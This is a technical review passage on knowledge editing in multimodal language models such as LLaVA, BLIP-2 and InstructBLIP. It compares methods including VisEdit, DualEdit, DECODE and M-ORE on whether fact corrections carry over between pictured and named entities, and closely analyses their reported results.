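None of the studies of late recognition changed a model's weights, so their implications for editing are inferred. Suppose an editor corrects the Space Needle's city with a ROME-style change to the layer 4 MLP, using the key k at the last token of the name. A text question that names the Space Needle produces almost the same key, so it gets nearly the full correction. With a photograph, LLaVA may have no position at layer 4 whose key resembles k. If λ is 0.01 and keys have length 1, a closest match with a cosine of 0.05 would get only 5 per cent of the correction. The model would then give the new city in answer to the text question but still give the old one when asked about the photograph.

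In LLaVA, an edit in a later layer, after the entity's identity has reached the question's token positions, might correct the answer to the picture question. The edit must still come early enough for attention to carry the new city to the end of the prompt, which could leave only a few usable layers. In Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single early edit has a better chance of working for both the name and the picture, because recall from either seems to use early MLPs. The photograph and the name would still have to produce similar keys, which using the same layer doesn't guarantee. The best layer may therefore depend on how the model learned to connect pictures with text, and a layer chosen by tuning on LLaVA may work poorly on Qwen.

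MultEdit's success at layer 2 of LLaVA is compatible with this, because its key comes from "this building" and not from the name. But the probe results make it more likely that such an edit also changes the answer for other buildings, since the early state at "building" seems to contain little about which building the picture shows.

In-context editing, which places corrections in the prompt, comes closest to a direct test. Paraselli and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B corrections about which country a building is in, identifying the building by name. The model still gave its stored answer in 2.2 per cent of cases when the question named the building, and in 83.0 per cent when it showed a picture. The cause is not quite the one described above, since here the model readily retrieves the old fact from the picture but fails to connect the picture with the correction.

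This effect varied widely between models and kinds of fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the stored country for 21.8 per cent of named buildings and 34.8 per cent of pictured ones, while the larger Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference. Asking the models to identify the entity and reason first did not reliably help. On the three kinds of fact with the largest gaps, the difference between pictures and names was still 15.9 points for Gemma-3-12B, 27.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 30.6 for Ministral-3-8B. Attaching the correction to the same photograph instead of the name brought the rate of stored answers close to the rate for named entities. Using a different photograph of the same person or building gave a smaller improvement.

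## Editing visual-token and text-token states inside the backbone

Some editing methods leave the backbone's weights unchanged and train a small added module, an adapter, to alter the hidden states at chosen token positions. *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VisEdit, which alters states only at visual-token positions. *DualEdit* alters them at both visual-token and text-token positions.

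The "visual layers" in *DualEdit* are layers of the language backbone. An edit at visual layer 19 changes the states at the visual-token positions in backbone layer 19 and leaves the image encoder and the connector unchanged. The results below therefore compare edits at two sets of positions within the backbone and do not measure the effect of editing an image encoder.

### How VisEdit attributes an answer to visual tokens

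Chen and colleagues began by asking which layers write the answer. The final state at the last position is the sum of the starting state and everything the attention and MLP blocks add there. An output matrix U turns that sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary. One can therefore multiply a single block's output r by U and see how much it adds to the score of a key token o, such as "Seattle". Their measure is

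C(r) = √( softmax(rU)ₒ · (rU)ₒ / m )

where m is the largest absolute score that any block gives the key token. The first factor is the probability the token would get from this block alone, and the rest compares its raw score with the largest one. In LLaVA-1.5, deep layers contributed much more than shallow ones. When the researchers substituted wrong answers for the key tokens, the contributions fell by an order of magnitude.

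This measure counts only what a block adds directly to the answer. If an early MLP retrieves "Seattle" and a later attention layer copies it to the end of the prompt, the measure attributes the answer to the attention layer. So the result is compatible with the early effects that Basu and colleagues found, and it can't show where the model stores a fact.

The second step looks for the visual tokens that the deep layers draw on. The researchers added strong noise to the state of one visual token, kept the others fixed, and recomputed the next attention output at the last position. If a is the original output and ã the new one, the token's contribution is

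½ (1 − cos(a, ã))

which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it reverses. In heat maps for LLaVA-1.5, the important regions in layers 0 to 10 had no clear meaning. From layer 19 on they matched the question, so that a question about a traffic light's colour highlighted the traffic light. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather the question at the last position and the later layers use it to extract information from the picture. They judged the maps by eye on a small number of examples, but the timing agrees with the visual-token swaps of Cohen and colleagues, which stopped changing the answer at about layer 20.

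### The VisEdit adapter

VisEdit places its adapter just before the layers with high contributions, at layer 18 in LLaVA-1.5, 19 in BLIP-2 and 17 in MiniGPT-4. To store an edit, it runs the model once on the photograph, the question and the new answer, and keeps the states at that layer as a matrix E. When a later input arrives with visual-token states H, the adapter computes

A = softmax(H W₁ (E W₂)ᵀ) E W₃

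H′ = H + s × A

The first line is cross-attention. Each visual token compares itself with every stored state, and receives a weighted sum of them after a learned transformation. The second line adds the result to the original states. The vector s holds a number between 0 and 1 for each visual token, and a small network called the influence mapper sets it:

sₙ = σ( f₁(Hₙ) · f₂(e) )

Here e is the stored state at the end of the edited question, f₁ and f₂ are two small networks, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The mapper learns to give high values for the edited picture and its variants and low values for unrelated pictures. For LLaVA-1.5, the adapter has 33 million weights and takes about two days to train on two GPUs, after which new edits need no further training.

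The stored states include states for the new answer's tokens, so the adapter can pass "Seattle" to the visual positions, where later attention layers can pick it up. In one example, the researchers edited "skateboarding" to "football". The maps show that the edited model still drew on the skateboard region, though it answered "football". The researchers conclude that the adapter turned the skateboard's representation into one of football. The maps would look the same if those positions now carried only the word "football", so the example isn't evidence that VisEdit corrects the model's visual representation.

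VisEdit also makes the same change to a picture whatever the user asks about it, because neither the visual-token states nor the influence mapper depends on the current question. After an edit to the Space Needle's city, the model would use the same altered tokens to answer a question about the tower's height. The five standard measures don't test the edit's effect on such questions.

The adapter's depth mattered less than the attribution results might suggest. On BLIP-2's visual questions, reliability was 95.1 per cent with the adapter at layer 0, 98.8 at layer 19 and 97.5 at layer 25, but fell to 86.2 at layer 30. Multimodal locality was 84.5 at layer 0 and 92.3 at layer 19. An adapter at layer 0 changes little more than the backbone's input, so the result there is further evidence that changing only the input is not what makes connector edits weak.

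The influence mapper mainly keeps an edit from changing the model's answers about other images. Without it, VisEdit's multimodal locality on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 94.1 to 83.8, while reliability fell only from 96.0 to 93.1.

### Attention scores and noise in DualEdit

*DualEdit* begins by criticizing VisEdit for ignoring the text positions. It reports that, across 1,000 samples in LLaVA-1.5, the average text token received far more attention than the average visual token, and only a few visual tokens had high attention scores.

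That comparison partly reflects the number of tokens. Suppose half of the attention goes to 576 visual tokens and half to 12 text tokens. The average text token then receives 48 times as much attention as the average visual token, even though the image as a whole receives as much as the question.

They also added Gaussian noise to the visual states, the text states or both, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output distribution moved. The sensitive layers differed for visual and text states, and the effect of disturbing both was not the sum of the separate effects. As with causal tracing, the layers this test identifies may not be the best ones to edit. For the final design, they compared adapters at different layers directly and chose layer 16 for text positions and layer 19 for visual positions.

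The adapters use the same cross-attention as VisEdit, with separate matrices for text and visual positions:

Ĥ = softmax(H W₁ (E W₂)ᵀ) E W₃

H now stands for either the text states or the visual states at the chosen layer, and Ĥ for the edited ones. A gate takes the place of the influence mapper. It compares the last-token state of the stored edit, e, with that of the new input, q:

cos(e, q) = e·q / (‖e‖ ‖q‖)

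If the cosine exceeds a threshold τ, both adapters run. Otherwise the input passes through the original model. The threshold is 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8 for BLIP-2. With τ = 0.6, a reworded question with a cosine of 0.9 would get the edit, and a question about a dog with a cosine of 0.3 would not.

### Text positions against visual positions

Before adding the gate, *DualEdit* tested one adapter at a time in four neighbouring layers. All figures are percentages.

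| Edited positions | Layer | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Text locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 | 97.79 | 97.23 | 97.48 | 85.28 | 71.28 |
| Text | 17 | 97.83 | 97.41 | 97.59 | 86.71 | 71.90 |
| Text | 18 | 97.74 | 97.26 | 97.35 | 92.40 | 71.94 |
| Text | 19 | 97.75 | 96.75 | 97.52 | 89.18 | 80.05 |
| Visual | 16 | 95.82 | 95.35 | 95.76 | 100.00 | 76.68 |
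| Visual | 17 | 96.05 | 95.31 | 95.72 | 100.00 | 76.14 |
| Visual | 18 | 95.86 | 95.30 | 95.42 | 100.00 | 75.58 |
| Visual | 19 | 95.89 | 94.59 | 95.49 | 100.00 | 77.96 |

The paper presents these exploratory experiments as work on LLaVA-1.5, but the whole table probably describes BLIP-2. Its reliability and generality figures for text layer 16 and visual layer 19 are identical to those in the paper's later results for BLIP-2 on visual questions.

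The visual-position adapter has a text locality of 100 because a text-only question gives it no visual tokens to change.

Edits at the text positions are more reliable at every layer, but always by less than two points. Both adapters read the same stored states, which include the new answer, and both are trained to produce it. A change at the visual positions in layers 16 to 19 can still reach the end of the prompt through later attention, so either adapter can affect the output. The gap is also close to the difference between two reported results for VisEdit on BLIP-2. Chen and colleagues report a reliability of 98.83, higher than any text row in the table, while *DualEdit* lists 97.34.

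The order reverses on captions, so neither set of positions is better in general. With the gate on, editing only the text positions gave a reliability of 82.6 per cent, against 94.0 for the visual positions. A caption has to describe the whole picture, and that description may be easier to change at the positions that hold the picture's information.

### What the gate contributes

Running both adapters with and without the gate separates its effect from that of the site. These are the results for BLIP-2's visual questions:

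| Edited positions | Reliability, with or without gate | Text locality, no gate | Text locality, gate | Multimodal locality, no gate | Multimodal locality, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, layer 16 | 97.79 | 85.28 | 100.00 | 71.28 | 99.88 |
| Visual, layer 19 | 95.89 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 77.96 | 99.90 |
| Both | 98.29 | 90.53 | 100.00 | 72.02 | 99.89 |

The gate raises multimodal locality by 22 to 29 points and doesn't change reliability. With it, the three sites are equally good at leaving unrelated answers alone, and they differ by at most 2.4 points in reliability. On these tests, the gate therefore makes the choice of positions matter much less than it might otherwise.

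The gate can't completely replace the choice of layer, because an edit that fails on its own input will still fail with the gate open. With both adapters at layer 30 and no gate, reliability was only 55.0 per cent. Adapters at text layer 1 and visual layer 2 reached 93.5 per cent reliability, but multimodal locality was 31.3 per cent. A gate might restore most of the lost locality, though *DualEdit* doesn't report that combination.

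On captions the gate matters much less. The ablation table gives an average over the five measures of 96.38 without it and 97.97 with it. (The accompanying text quotes 81.77 for the first figure and so claims a gain of 16.2 points, but its own table doesn't support that.)

The full method compares with VisEdit as follows on visual questions. Text locality is 100 in every row.

| Model | Editor and source of the figures | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Multimodal locality |
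|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VisEdit, Chen and colleagues | 98.83 | 98.63 | 97.90 | 92.30 |
| BLIP-2 | VisEdit, *DualEdit* | 97.34 | 96.62 | 96.96 | 84.90 |
| BLIP-2 | DualEdit, *DualEdit* | 98.29 | 97.89 | 98.05 | 99.89 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VisEdit, Chen and colleagues | 95.99 | 95.78 | 94.71 | 94.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VisEdit, *DualEdit* | 95.78 | 94.21 | 94.37 | 91.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | DualEdit, *DualEdit* | 96.94 | 96.43 | 96.20 | 99.61 |

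The clear advantage is in multimodal locality, and it comes from the gate. The second adapter improves reliability by about one point on LLaVA-1.5 and not at all on BLIP-2, compared with the figures reported in the VisEdit paper.

How well a gate works also depends on what it compares. SERAC's classifier is a kind of gate, yet SERAC's multimodal locality on BLIP-2 is only 0.33 per cent. *DualEdit* found that similarity between last-token states separated edited from unrelated inputs, while similarity between ordinary visual or text states did not. The last-token state can reflect both the picture and the question. However, the unrelated inputs in these tests differ from the edit in both picture and question, which makes them easy to reject.

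### The edited question with another picture

An edit's success on the original input does not reliably predict its effect on other inputs. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied edits to LLaVA-1.5 that had fully succeeded on the original input. Of these, 28.6 per cent failed to carry over to reworded questions or new pictures, 7.2 per cent affected unrelated inputs and 2.0 per cent did both. The hidden states of both visual and text tokens responded most strongly to an edit in the deeper backbone layers, which is consistent with the depths that VisEdit and DualEdit use.

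Leakage looks far worse when the test inputs resemble the edit. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* describes an edit that makes a model answer that a boy's shoes are black. The edited model still answered "black" when the researchers asked about the shoes in a picture of yellow ones, and when they gave it no picture. They use the term "transient blindness" for this reliance on the wording of a question over the picture.

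Their test set, De-VQA, recombines questions and pictures. For each edit, it retrieves a similar question with its picture, an unrelated question with its picture, and a text-only question. It then mixes them, for example by pairing the edited question with the unrelated picture. In most of the new tests, the score is the share of cases in which the model does not give the edited answer, so a model that answered nonsense would score well.

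The researchers applied MEND to the last three backbone layers and, separately, to the last three layers of the Q-Former, which they call the visual encoder. Each table cell shows the BLIP-2 figure before the slash and the MiniGPT-4 figure after it. Higher figures are better.

| Input after the edit | Backbone edit | Connector edit | Backbone edit with added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, unrelated picture | 7.0 / 3.0 | 68.5 / 94.5 | 48.5 / 62.0 |
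| Edited question, picture from a similar question | 6.0 / 1.0 | 54.0 / 56.5 | 25.0 / 52.0 |
| Edited question, no picture | 4.0 / 8.5 | 100.0 / 98.0 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
| Unrelated question, edited picture | 68.5 / 84.0 | 12.2 / 20.1 | 69.5 / 68.4 |

After a backbone edit, the edited question produced the new answer more than 90 per cent of the time, whatever the picture showed. The connector edit did much better when the picture changed, but badly when the picture stayed the same and the question changed. The backbone edit seems to tie "Seattle" to the question, while the connector edit seems to tie it to the photograph. The connector edit was also worse at its main task, with reliability and generality more than 20 points lower.

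### Token analysis and the added losses

To explain the blindness, the researchers traced which tokens influence the answer. They start from the last token's final state h and split it into the previous layer's state, the attention output a and the MLP output. They score the attention output by

‖h − a‖ / Σⱼ ‖h − j‖ + cos(h, a)

where j runs over the three components. If the score is high enough, they add the tokens that receive the most attention to a list, and repeat the procedure for those tokens one layer down. The ratio of image-token to text-token scores then measures how much each layer relies on the picture. In the edited layers this ratio was much lower after MEND than in the original model.

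The score is an odd measure of influence because its first term rises as the attention output moves away from the state, while its second rises as their directions agree. The researchers checked the score by masking the tokens it rated unimportant. Masking them in only the top layers preserved at least 87 per cent of performance. When the masking started at layer 20, BLIP-2 kept 24 per cent of its performance on visual questions, so the tracing is credible mainly near the output.

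A simpler comparison, of how far the edit moved the output distributions at image and text tokens, supports the same conclusion. For inputs resembling the edit, MEND changed the distributions at image tokens only about 2 per cent as much as those at text tokens. Despite this uneven change, the model may still be using the picture, extracting "yellow" from it before the edit overrides that answer. Checking whether "yellow" remains the second most likely answer would help to distinguish this from a model that has stopped using the picture.

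Their remedy adds a term to the loss that trains MEND's auxiliary network:

L = 0.1 L_edit + L_loc + L_new

L_new = Σₓ KL( p_θ(·|x) ‖ p_θ′(·|x) )

L_edit trains the model to give the new answer, and L_loc limits changes to its outputs on unrelated inputs. The new term penalizes any change in the output distribution for three kinds of input x that might wrongly trigger the new answer: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. The researchers call these losses adversarial because of how the examples are chosen, not because they use a second network as an adversary.

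The last column of the table above shows the effect. MiniGPT-4's score also rose from 1 to 52 per cent on the edited question with the picture from a similar question, a combination the new term doesn't train on. The edited layers are the same as before, so they must already have had enough information to distinguish many of the pictures. Much of the blindness therefore came from how MEND was trained, and moving the edit elsewhere isn't the only way to reduce it.

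The reported average locality gain of 17 per cent matches the mean improvement over plain MEND in percentage points, across nine locality tests, two models and two datasets. For individual model and dataset pairs, the gain ranges from 7 to 30 points. One of the nine tests is doubtful because it uses a similar question about the edited picture and counts the new answer as an error, although that answer is correct if the question is a paraphrase.

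The losses also have a cost. Reliability on BLIP-2's visual questions fell only from 99.9 to 98.5 per cent, but ordinary multimodal locality fell from 95.6 to 80.5 in most of the paper's tables. (One table gives the starting value as 75.6, which would make it a gain.)

Results on De-VQA also cast doubt on whether a gate solves the problem. SERAC scored 5.9 per cent on BLIP-2 when the tests mismatched question and picture. LiveEdit, which routes each input to small stored modules, scored zero when the edited question came with an unrelated picture. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* did not test VisEdit or DualEdit, whose last-token gate might do better. But in LLaVA the identity of a pictured object reaches the question's token positions only in the middle to late layers. If the gate reads the last token at or before layer 16, where the text adapter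 acts, "Which city is this building in?" may produce similar states for the Space Needle and the CN Tower. Measuring the cosine similarity between these states for pairs of buildings would show whether any threshold can stop an edit about the Space Needle from changing the answer for the CN Tower.

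## Separate neurons for pictured and named entities

After an edit made through a photograph, a model may give the new answer when asked about the photograph but the old one when asked in words alone. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this editing decoupling failure in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*. They argue that questions with a picture and questions without one rely on almost entirely different neurons in the language backbone. Their editor, DECODE, therefore writes the new fact to both groups of neurons. If a model stores each fact twice, correcting one copy won't be enough. But the evidence for double storage is weak, and some of DECODE's own results count against it.

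### Three forms of one question

Fu and colleagues started from MMKE-Bench and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite its questions in three forms. For the Space Needle, they would look like this:

- Text only: "Which city is the Space Needle in?"
- Picture with an indirect reference: a photograph and "Which city is the building in the photo in?"
- Picture with the name: the same photograph and "Which city is the Space Needle in?"

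For each form, they scored every neuron in the backbone's MLPs. A neuron here is one entry of the vector that enters an MLP's second matrix. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the state. Write oᵢ for the activation of neuron i at the last position of the prompt, wᵢ for its output weights and uₜ for the output vector of token t. The contribution score is

s(i, t) = oᵢ (wᵢ · uₜ)

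This is the amount the neuron adds directly to the token's raw score. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a product wᵢ · uₜ of 0.4 for "Seattle" adds 1.2 to that token's raw score. Fu and colleagues ranked all neurons by this amount and compared the top 50, 100 and 1,000 across the three forms.

In InstructBLIP, which connects a Q-Former to a Vicuna backbone, the top 50 neurons for the text-only form and the top 50 for the indirect picture form had an overlap of 0.018. For the top 1,000, the overlap was 0.022. The two picture forms had an overlap of about 0.93, although only one of them contains the name. The text-only neurons were mostly in deep layers and the picture neurons in shallower ones.

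In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the top neurons were instead mostly in deep layers for all three forms. The overlap between text and picture neurons was again low in LLaVA-1.5 but about 0.3 in Qwen-VL, so InstructBLIP is an extreme case.

Fu and colleagues predicted from these figures that an edit made through a picture would mainly change the picture neurons. A text-only question would then still use the unedited neurons and get the old answer.

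### How much the overlap proves

The contribution score, like the measure behind VisEdit, misses MLPs that retrieve a fact early when later layers write the answer. Two forms of a question could therefore use the same early MLPs but different late neurons, and their top 50 neurons would hardly overlap.

One of DECODE's failures shows the difference between storing a fact and writing a word. The edit targeted the fact that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The neuron with the highest text score promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it seems to help write the first letters of "warbler" and probably has nothing to do with birds.

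In another example, the picture neurons don't look much like stored facts either. When InstructBLIP was asked for the country of origin of an Angora rabbit in a photograph, its top neuron promoted "hole", "golf" and "course". The same neuron ranked first when the question also named the rabbit. Some neurons may rank highly whenever there is a picture. That alone could produce an overlap of 0.93 between the two forms of the question with a picture, and almost none with the text-only form, wherever the model stores its facts.

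Pairing a question that names the entity with a blank picture would help to test this. If the blank picture also replaced most of the top text neurons, we could infer little about the entity from their absence from the picture lists. A stronger, causal test would be to switch off the text neurons and check whether the model could still answer the picture question.

The overlap is low but still well above chance. InstructBLIP's backbone has 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about three. If the reported overlap is the shared fraction of each set, the actual sets share 22 neurons.

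### Editing both groups

DECODE adds a learned vector to the output weights of each selected neuron. It selects 40 neurons per group in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and 20 in InstructBLIP. In LLaVA, it changes at most 80 × 4,096 numbers (about 330,000), which is less than 1 per cent of the number in one MLP output matrix.

The edit has two stages, one for each group. DECODE trains the text neurons on the text-only question and the picture neurons on the question with the picture. In each stage, it minimizes

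−log P(new answer) + λ KL(edited outputs ‖ original outputs)

The second term is meant to protect unrelated knowledge. But in the formula as written, both terms use the edited question, so the penalty mainly limits how far the edit can go.

The table compares DECODE with four other editors, including FiNE, an earlier method that also changes selected neurons. Each cell gives the text-only figure before the slash and the figure with a picture after it. Reliability is measured by exact match. Locality measures how similar the model's outputs are before and after the edit, so these figures aren't comparable with the locality figures in earlier tables.

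| Editor | Reliability, InstructBLIP | Reliability, LLaVA-1.5 | Reliability, Qwen-VL | Locality, InstructBLIP | Locality, LLaVA-1.5 | Locality, Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 98.2 / 98.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 21.1 / 20.4 | 0.7 / 7.0 |
| SERAC | 28.1 / 99.6 | 26.6 / 99.6 | 27.8 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 96.2 / 97.9 |
| In-context editing | 10.8 / 3.8 | 36.5 / 13.1 | 84.7 / 25.2 | 2.5 / 1.6 | 9.2 / 38.1 | 43.6 / 72.8 |
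| FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 | 92.7 / 97.0 | 79.8 / 92.3 | 40.1 / 48.8 | 28.0 / 34.1 | 18.8 / 18.2 |
| DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 91.1 | 92.7 / 97.6 | 46.1 / 45.5 | 54.3 / 55.8 | 68.5 / 93.9 |

Averaged over reliability, generality and locality, DECODE has the best exact-match result on all three models. Its advantage over fine-tuning is in locality, since fine-tuning is more reliable in every column. (Exact match is hard on in-context editing. A looser match raises its reliability on LLaVA to 80.6 and 73.8.)

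The failure DECODE is meant to fix is most severe in SERAC, which changes no neurons in the original model. SERAC's classifier probably fails to match the text-only question to the stored edit. Fine-tuning does change the model, but its edits carry over to the text-only question almost every time. Only FiNE's results fit the neuron explanation, because its reliability is 4 to 18 points lower on text-only questions than on questions with a picture.

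Part of DECODE's advantage over FiNE may come from its training data. DECODE trains on the text-only question that is later used in the test, while Fu and colleagues say the baselines were trained on the picture form. Training FiNE on both forms would show how much the separate neuron groups add. In a comparison of editing locations, DECODE's separate stages did best, and editing the union of the two groups did better on average than editing only the neurons for the picture-with-name form.

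The scores after each editing stage come closest to a causal test of whether the neurons are separate. When Fu and colleagues edited only LLaVA's picture neurons, using picture questions, the model gave the new answer to 63.9 per cent of the text-only questions. When they edited the text neurons first, text-only reliability was 65.9 per cent. Then training only the picture neurons on picture questions raised it to 94.5 per cent. If text-only answers depended on separate neurons, this second stage should have changed that figure little.

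InstructBLIP also shows transfer, since editing only its text neurons changed 60.7 per cent of the answers with a picture. The results for the opposite order are less useful and may contain a copying error, because in every column the scores after the first stage nearly match those that the text-first order reached after both stages.

The form of the edit explains how this can happen. Let z_u be the vector that DECODE adds to neuron u. At any position, the MLP's output then changes by

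Σ_u o_u z_u

A neuron outside the top 40 for a question can still affect the answer if it is active. For example, if a picture neuron has an activation of 3 with the photograph and 1 without it, its push towards the new answer is a third as strong for the text-only question. The transfer therefore shows that the groups don't work in isolation, but it doesn't prove that the original fact was stored in one place.

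In InstructBLIP, editing 40 neurons per group instead of ten raised reliability with a picture from 65.2 to 99.1 per cent but lowered text locality from 55.9 to 37.4 per cent. LLaVA showed no steady trade-off, and its text locality was higher with 30 neurons than with ten or 50.

### Text edits tested on pictures

A 2025 benchmark tests transfer in the other direction. In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues edited facts through text and then asked about them with a picture. For *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, they changed the novel's author from John Fowles to William Gibson, then showed a picture of the book and asked, "Who is the author of the book in the image?" The title may be visible on the cover, so some of these questions may be easier than one about an unlabelled building.

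They also measured what they call stability by asking the same kind of question about a different entity, such as *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Its author should stay the same. Basu and colleagues had no controlled test of this kind for MultEdit. These are the results for text edits to LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

| Editor | Edited fact, named | Edited fact, pictured | Stability, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
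| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| In-context editing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, Fang and colleagues found the same order among the three editing methods that change weights. Fine-tuning succeeded on at least 99 per cent of the picture-based questions, MEND on 60 to 66 per cent and ROME on 27 to 30 per cent.

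ROME's drop is expected if recognition happens late, because the edit is tied to the entity's name, which doesn't appear in "the book in the image". Fine-tuning changed only the last backbone layer, which acts at the positions that produce the answer. Both forms of the question ask for an author in similar words, so this edit could carry over because of the wording, without changing any fact that the two forms share.

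The stability scores support this reading, since fine-tuning scored far lower than ROME. Editing through a picture lowered stability further, from 30.7 to 6.5 for fine-tuning and from 46.1 to 14.4 for MEND. An edited model that names William Gibson as the author of almost any pictured book will pass the transfer test without having learned a fact about a specific book.

To explain the differences in transfer, Fang and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons, which they identified by their effect on the probability P of the answer. For a neuron with activation a, they scaled the activation up from zero in m = 10 steps and added up the gradients:

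Attr = (a/m) Σₖ P′(ka/m), for k = 1, …, m

With many small steps, this sum approaches P(a) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability would drop if the neuron were switched off. Unlike DECODE's score, it includes effects that pass through later layers. But it scores each neuron separately, so it can miss a fact stored redundantly in several neurons.

They then calculated what share of the knowledge neurons for the picture question were also knowledge neurons for the text-only question about the same fact. ROME's edits carried over to the picture question in 75.7 per cent of cases where this share was at least 0.15, but in 1.5 per cent of cases where it was at most 0.05.

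This is stronger evidence than DECODE's overlap because it links shared neurons to the success of an edit. It also shows that edits can often transfer even when the overlap is small. The high-overlap group averaged only 0.18, so on average more than four-fifths of the picture question's neurons were missing from the text-only list.

However, the link may not be causal. If the model fails to recognize a book, the two questions will probably share few neurons and the edit will fail on the picture, wherever the model stores the author. Limiting the comparison to pictures that the model identifies correctly would remove this problem. An edit can also create overlap. In the group where the share was about 0.04 with ROME, it was 0.21 after fine-tuning.

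Across both studies, transfer depended heavily on the editing method. Text edits to the same LLaVA model carried over to the picture question 99 per cent of the time with fine-tuning and 31 per cent with ROME. A fixed storage location can't by itself explain that difference. An edit can carry over whenever the changed weights act on something both questions share, possibly only the last step before the answer.

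### Separate updates for the connector and the backbone

M-ORE, the editor introduced in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, separates vision and text in another way. It processes a stream of corrections one at a time, writing each to the visual projection layer in the connector and the MLP output matrices of the last seven backbone layers, and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Every edit contains a picture, and the standard tests include no text-only questions about the pictured entity, so M-ORE's results don't show whether it avoids editing decoupling failure.

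The separation concerns how M-ORE protects existing knowledge. The editor keeps a record C of the directions that earlier inputs used, and shrinks each new gradient step g along those directions:

ΔW = −η g (I + C)⁻¹, where C = Σ k kᵀ

Here η is the step size and the sum runs over the keys k of earlier inputs. The record uses squared activations, so large ones dominate it. In Qwen3-VL, the average output of the visual projection layer was 51.5, compared with 10.0 to 25.5 for representative MLP layers. BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL have a similar mismatch.

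Suppose pictures use one direction with activations of size 5 and text uses another with activations of size 1. After ten inputs of each kind, a shared record contains 250 for the first direction and 10 for the second. The next step shrinks to 1/251 of its size along the picture direction but only to 1/11 along the text direction. If the gradient was equally large in both, the edit now writes about 23 times as much into the direction that text uses. (The paper describes a shared record as biasing updates towards visual directions. Its formula has the opposite effect, but text is poorly protected either way.)

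M-ORE therefore keeps a separate record for each module and fills it only from the relevant token positions. To keep the cost of each edit constant, it writes only along a fixed set of orthogonal directions, 512 of them in LLaVA. Along one such direction, the step is proportional to

1 / (1 + λ + Σ z²)

where z is the activity of earlier inputs in that direction. For LLaVA, λ is 2,000, so the squared activity has to add up to about 2,000 before it halves the step.

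These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 on visual questions after 100 edits, in per cent. LiveEdit stores each edit in a separate small module.

| Editor | Reliability | Image generality | Text locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last backbone layer | 74.6 | 66.1 | 84.2 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 85.7 | 67.0 | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| MEND | 1.1 | 1.0 | 75.3 | 61.7 |
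| LiveEdit | 90.2 | 81.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| M-ORE | 97.4 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 91.9 |

Visual-side fine-tuning was more reliable than backbone fine-tuning here, and the gap was wider on BLIP-2, where they scored 58.4 and 26.0 per cent respectively. But Li and colleagues found the reverse on VLKEB, a benchmark with more natural visual knowledge updates, where backbone fine-tuning was ahead by 16 points on BLIP-2 and by 3 on LLaVA. So the ranking of the two sites isn't consistent over a long stream of edits either.

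By the paper's formulas, reliability tests each correction immediately after the editor makes it, and locality compares the model with its state one edit earlier. Neither measure shows whether the first correction still holds after the hundredth, or how much damage builds up. Some separate evidence on accumulated damage comes from LLaVA after 500 M-ORE edits. Its hidden states for unrelated inputs were still close to the originals, and its scores on general tests such as counting and reading text were largely unchanged.

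The paper's main ablations don't include a version with a shared record, so it is unclear how much the separate records help. The ablations do show that keeping the directions fixed matters, since letting them change during editing lowered the average score on captions after 100 edits from 90.7 to 72.6.

M-ORE's lead over LiveEdit also depends on the paper. On LLaVA's visual questions, M-ORE averages 93.1 in the original paper but 90.1 in the follow-up by Li and colleagues. LiveEdit scores 91.3 in both.

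That follow-up introduces ScopeEdit, which splits each backbone update into a local part and a shared part. It always writes the local part. It scales the shared part by how well the text features a and the picture features b agree:

γ = σ(β(cos(a, b) − τ)) × min(‖a‖, ‖b‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖)

σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, τ is a threshold and β sets how sharply the gate opens. The second factor makes the gate sensitive to differences in scale. If a has length 1 and b has length 5, it cuts the shared update to a fifth. The connector receives a single update, because Li and colleagues were concerned that splitting it might distort how the model aligns visual features.

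Li and colleagues tested this split directly on LLaVA's captions after 100 edits. Merging the two parts lowered image generality from 86.5 to 78.4 per cent, while reliability fell by less than a point. Writing the shared part at full strength every time raised image generality to 89.8 per cent but lowered text locality from 98.2 to 95.0. The benefit was much smaller on VLKEB, where ScopeEdit averaged 78.2 on LLaVA after 100 edits, compared with 77.9 for M-ORE.

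## Matching the edit site to a wrong identity or a wrong fact

M-ORE and ScopeEdit write every correction to both the connector and the backbone. A simpler rule would edit only the visual side when the model mistakes the building in a photograph for another, and only the backbone when it recognizes the building but gives the wrong city. For wrong facts, the rule follows largely from the architecture, since no visual-side edit can change the answer to a text-only question. For wrong identities, the rule needs testing, and the results are mixed.

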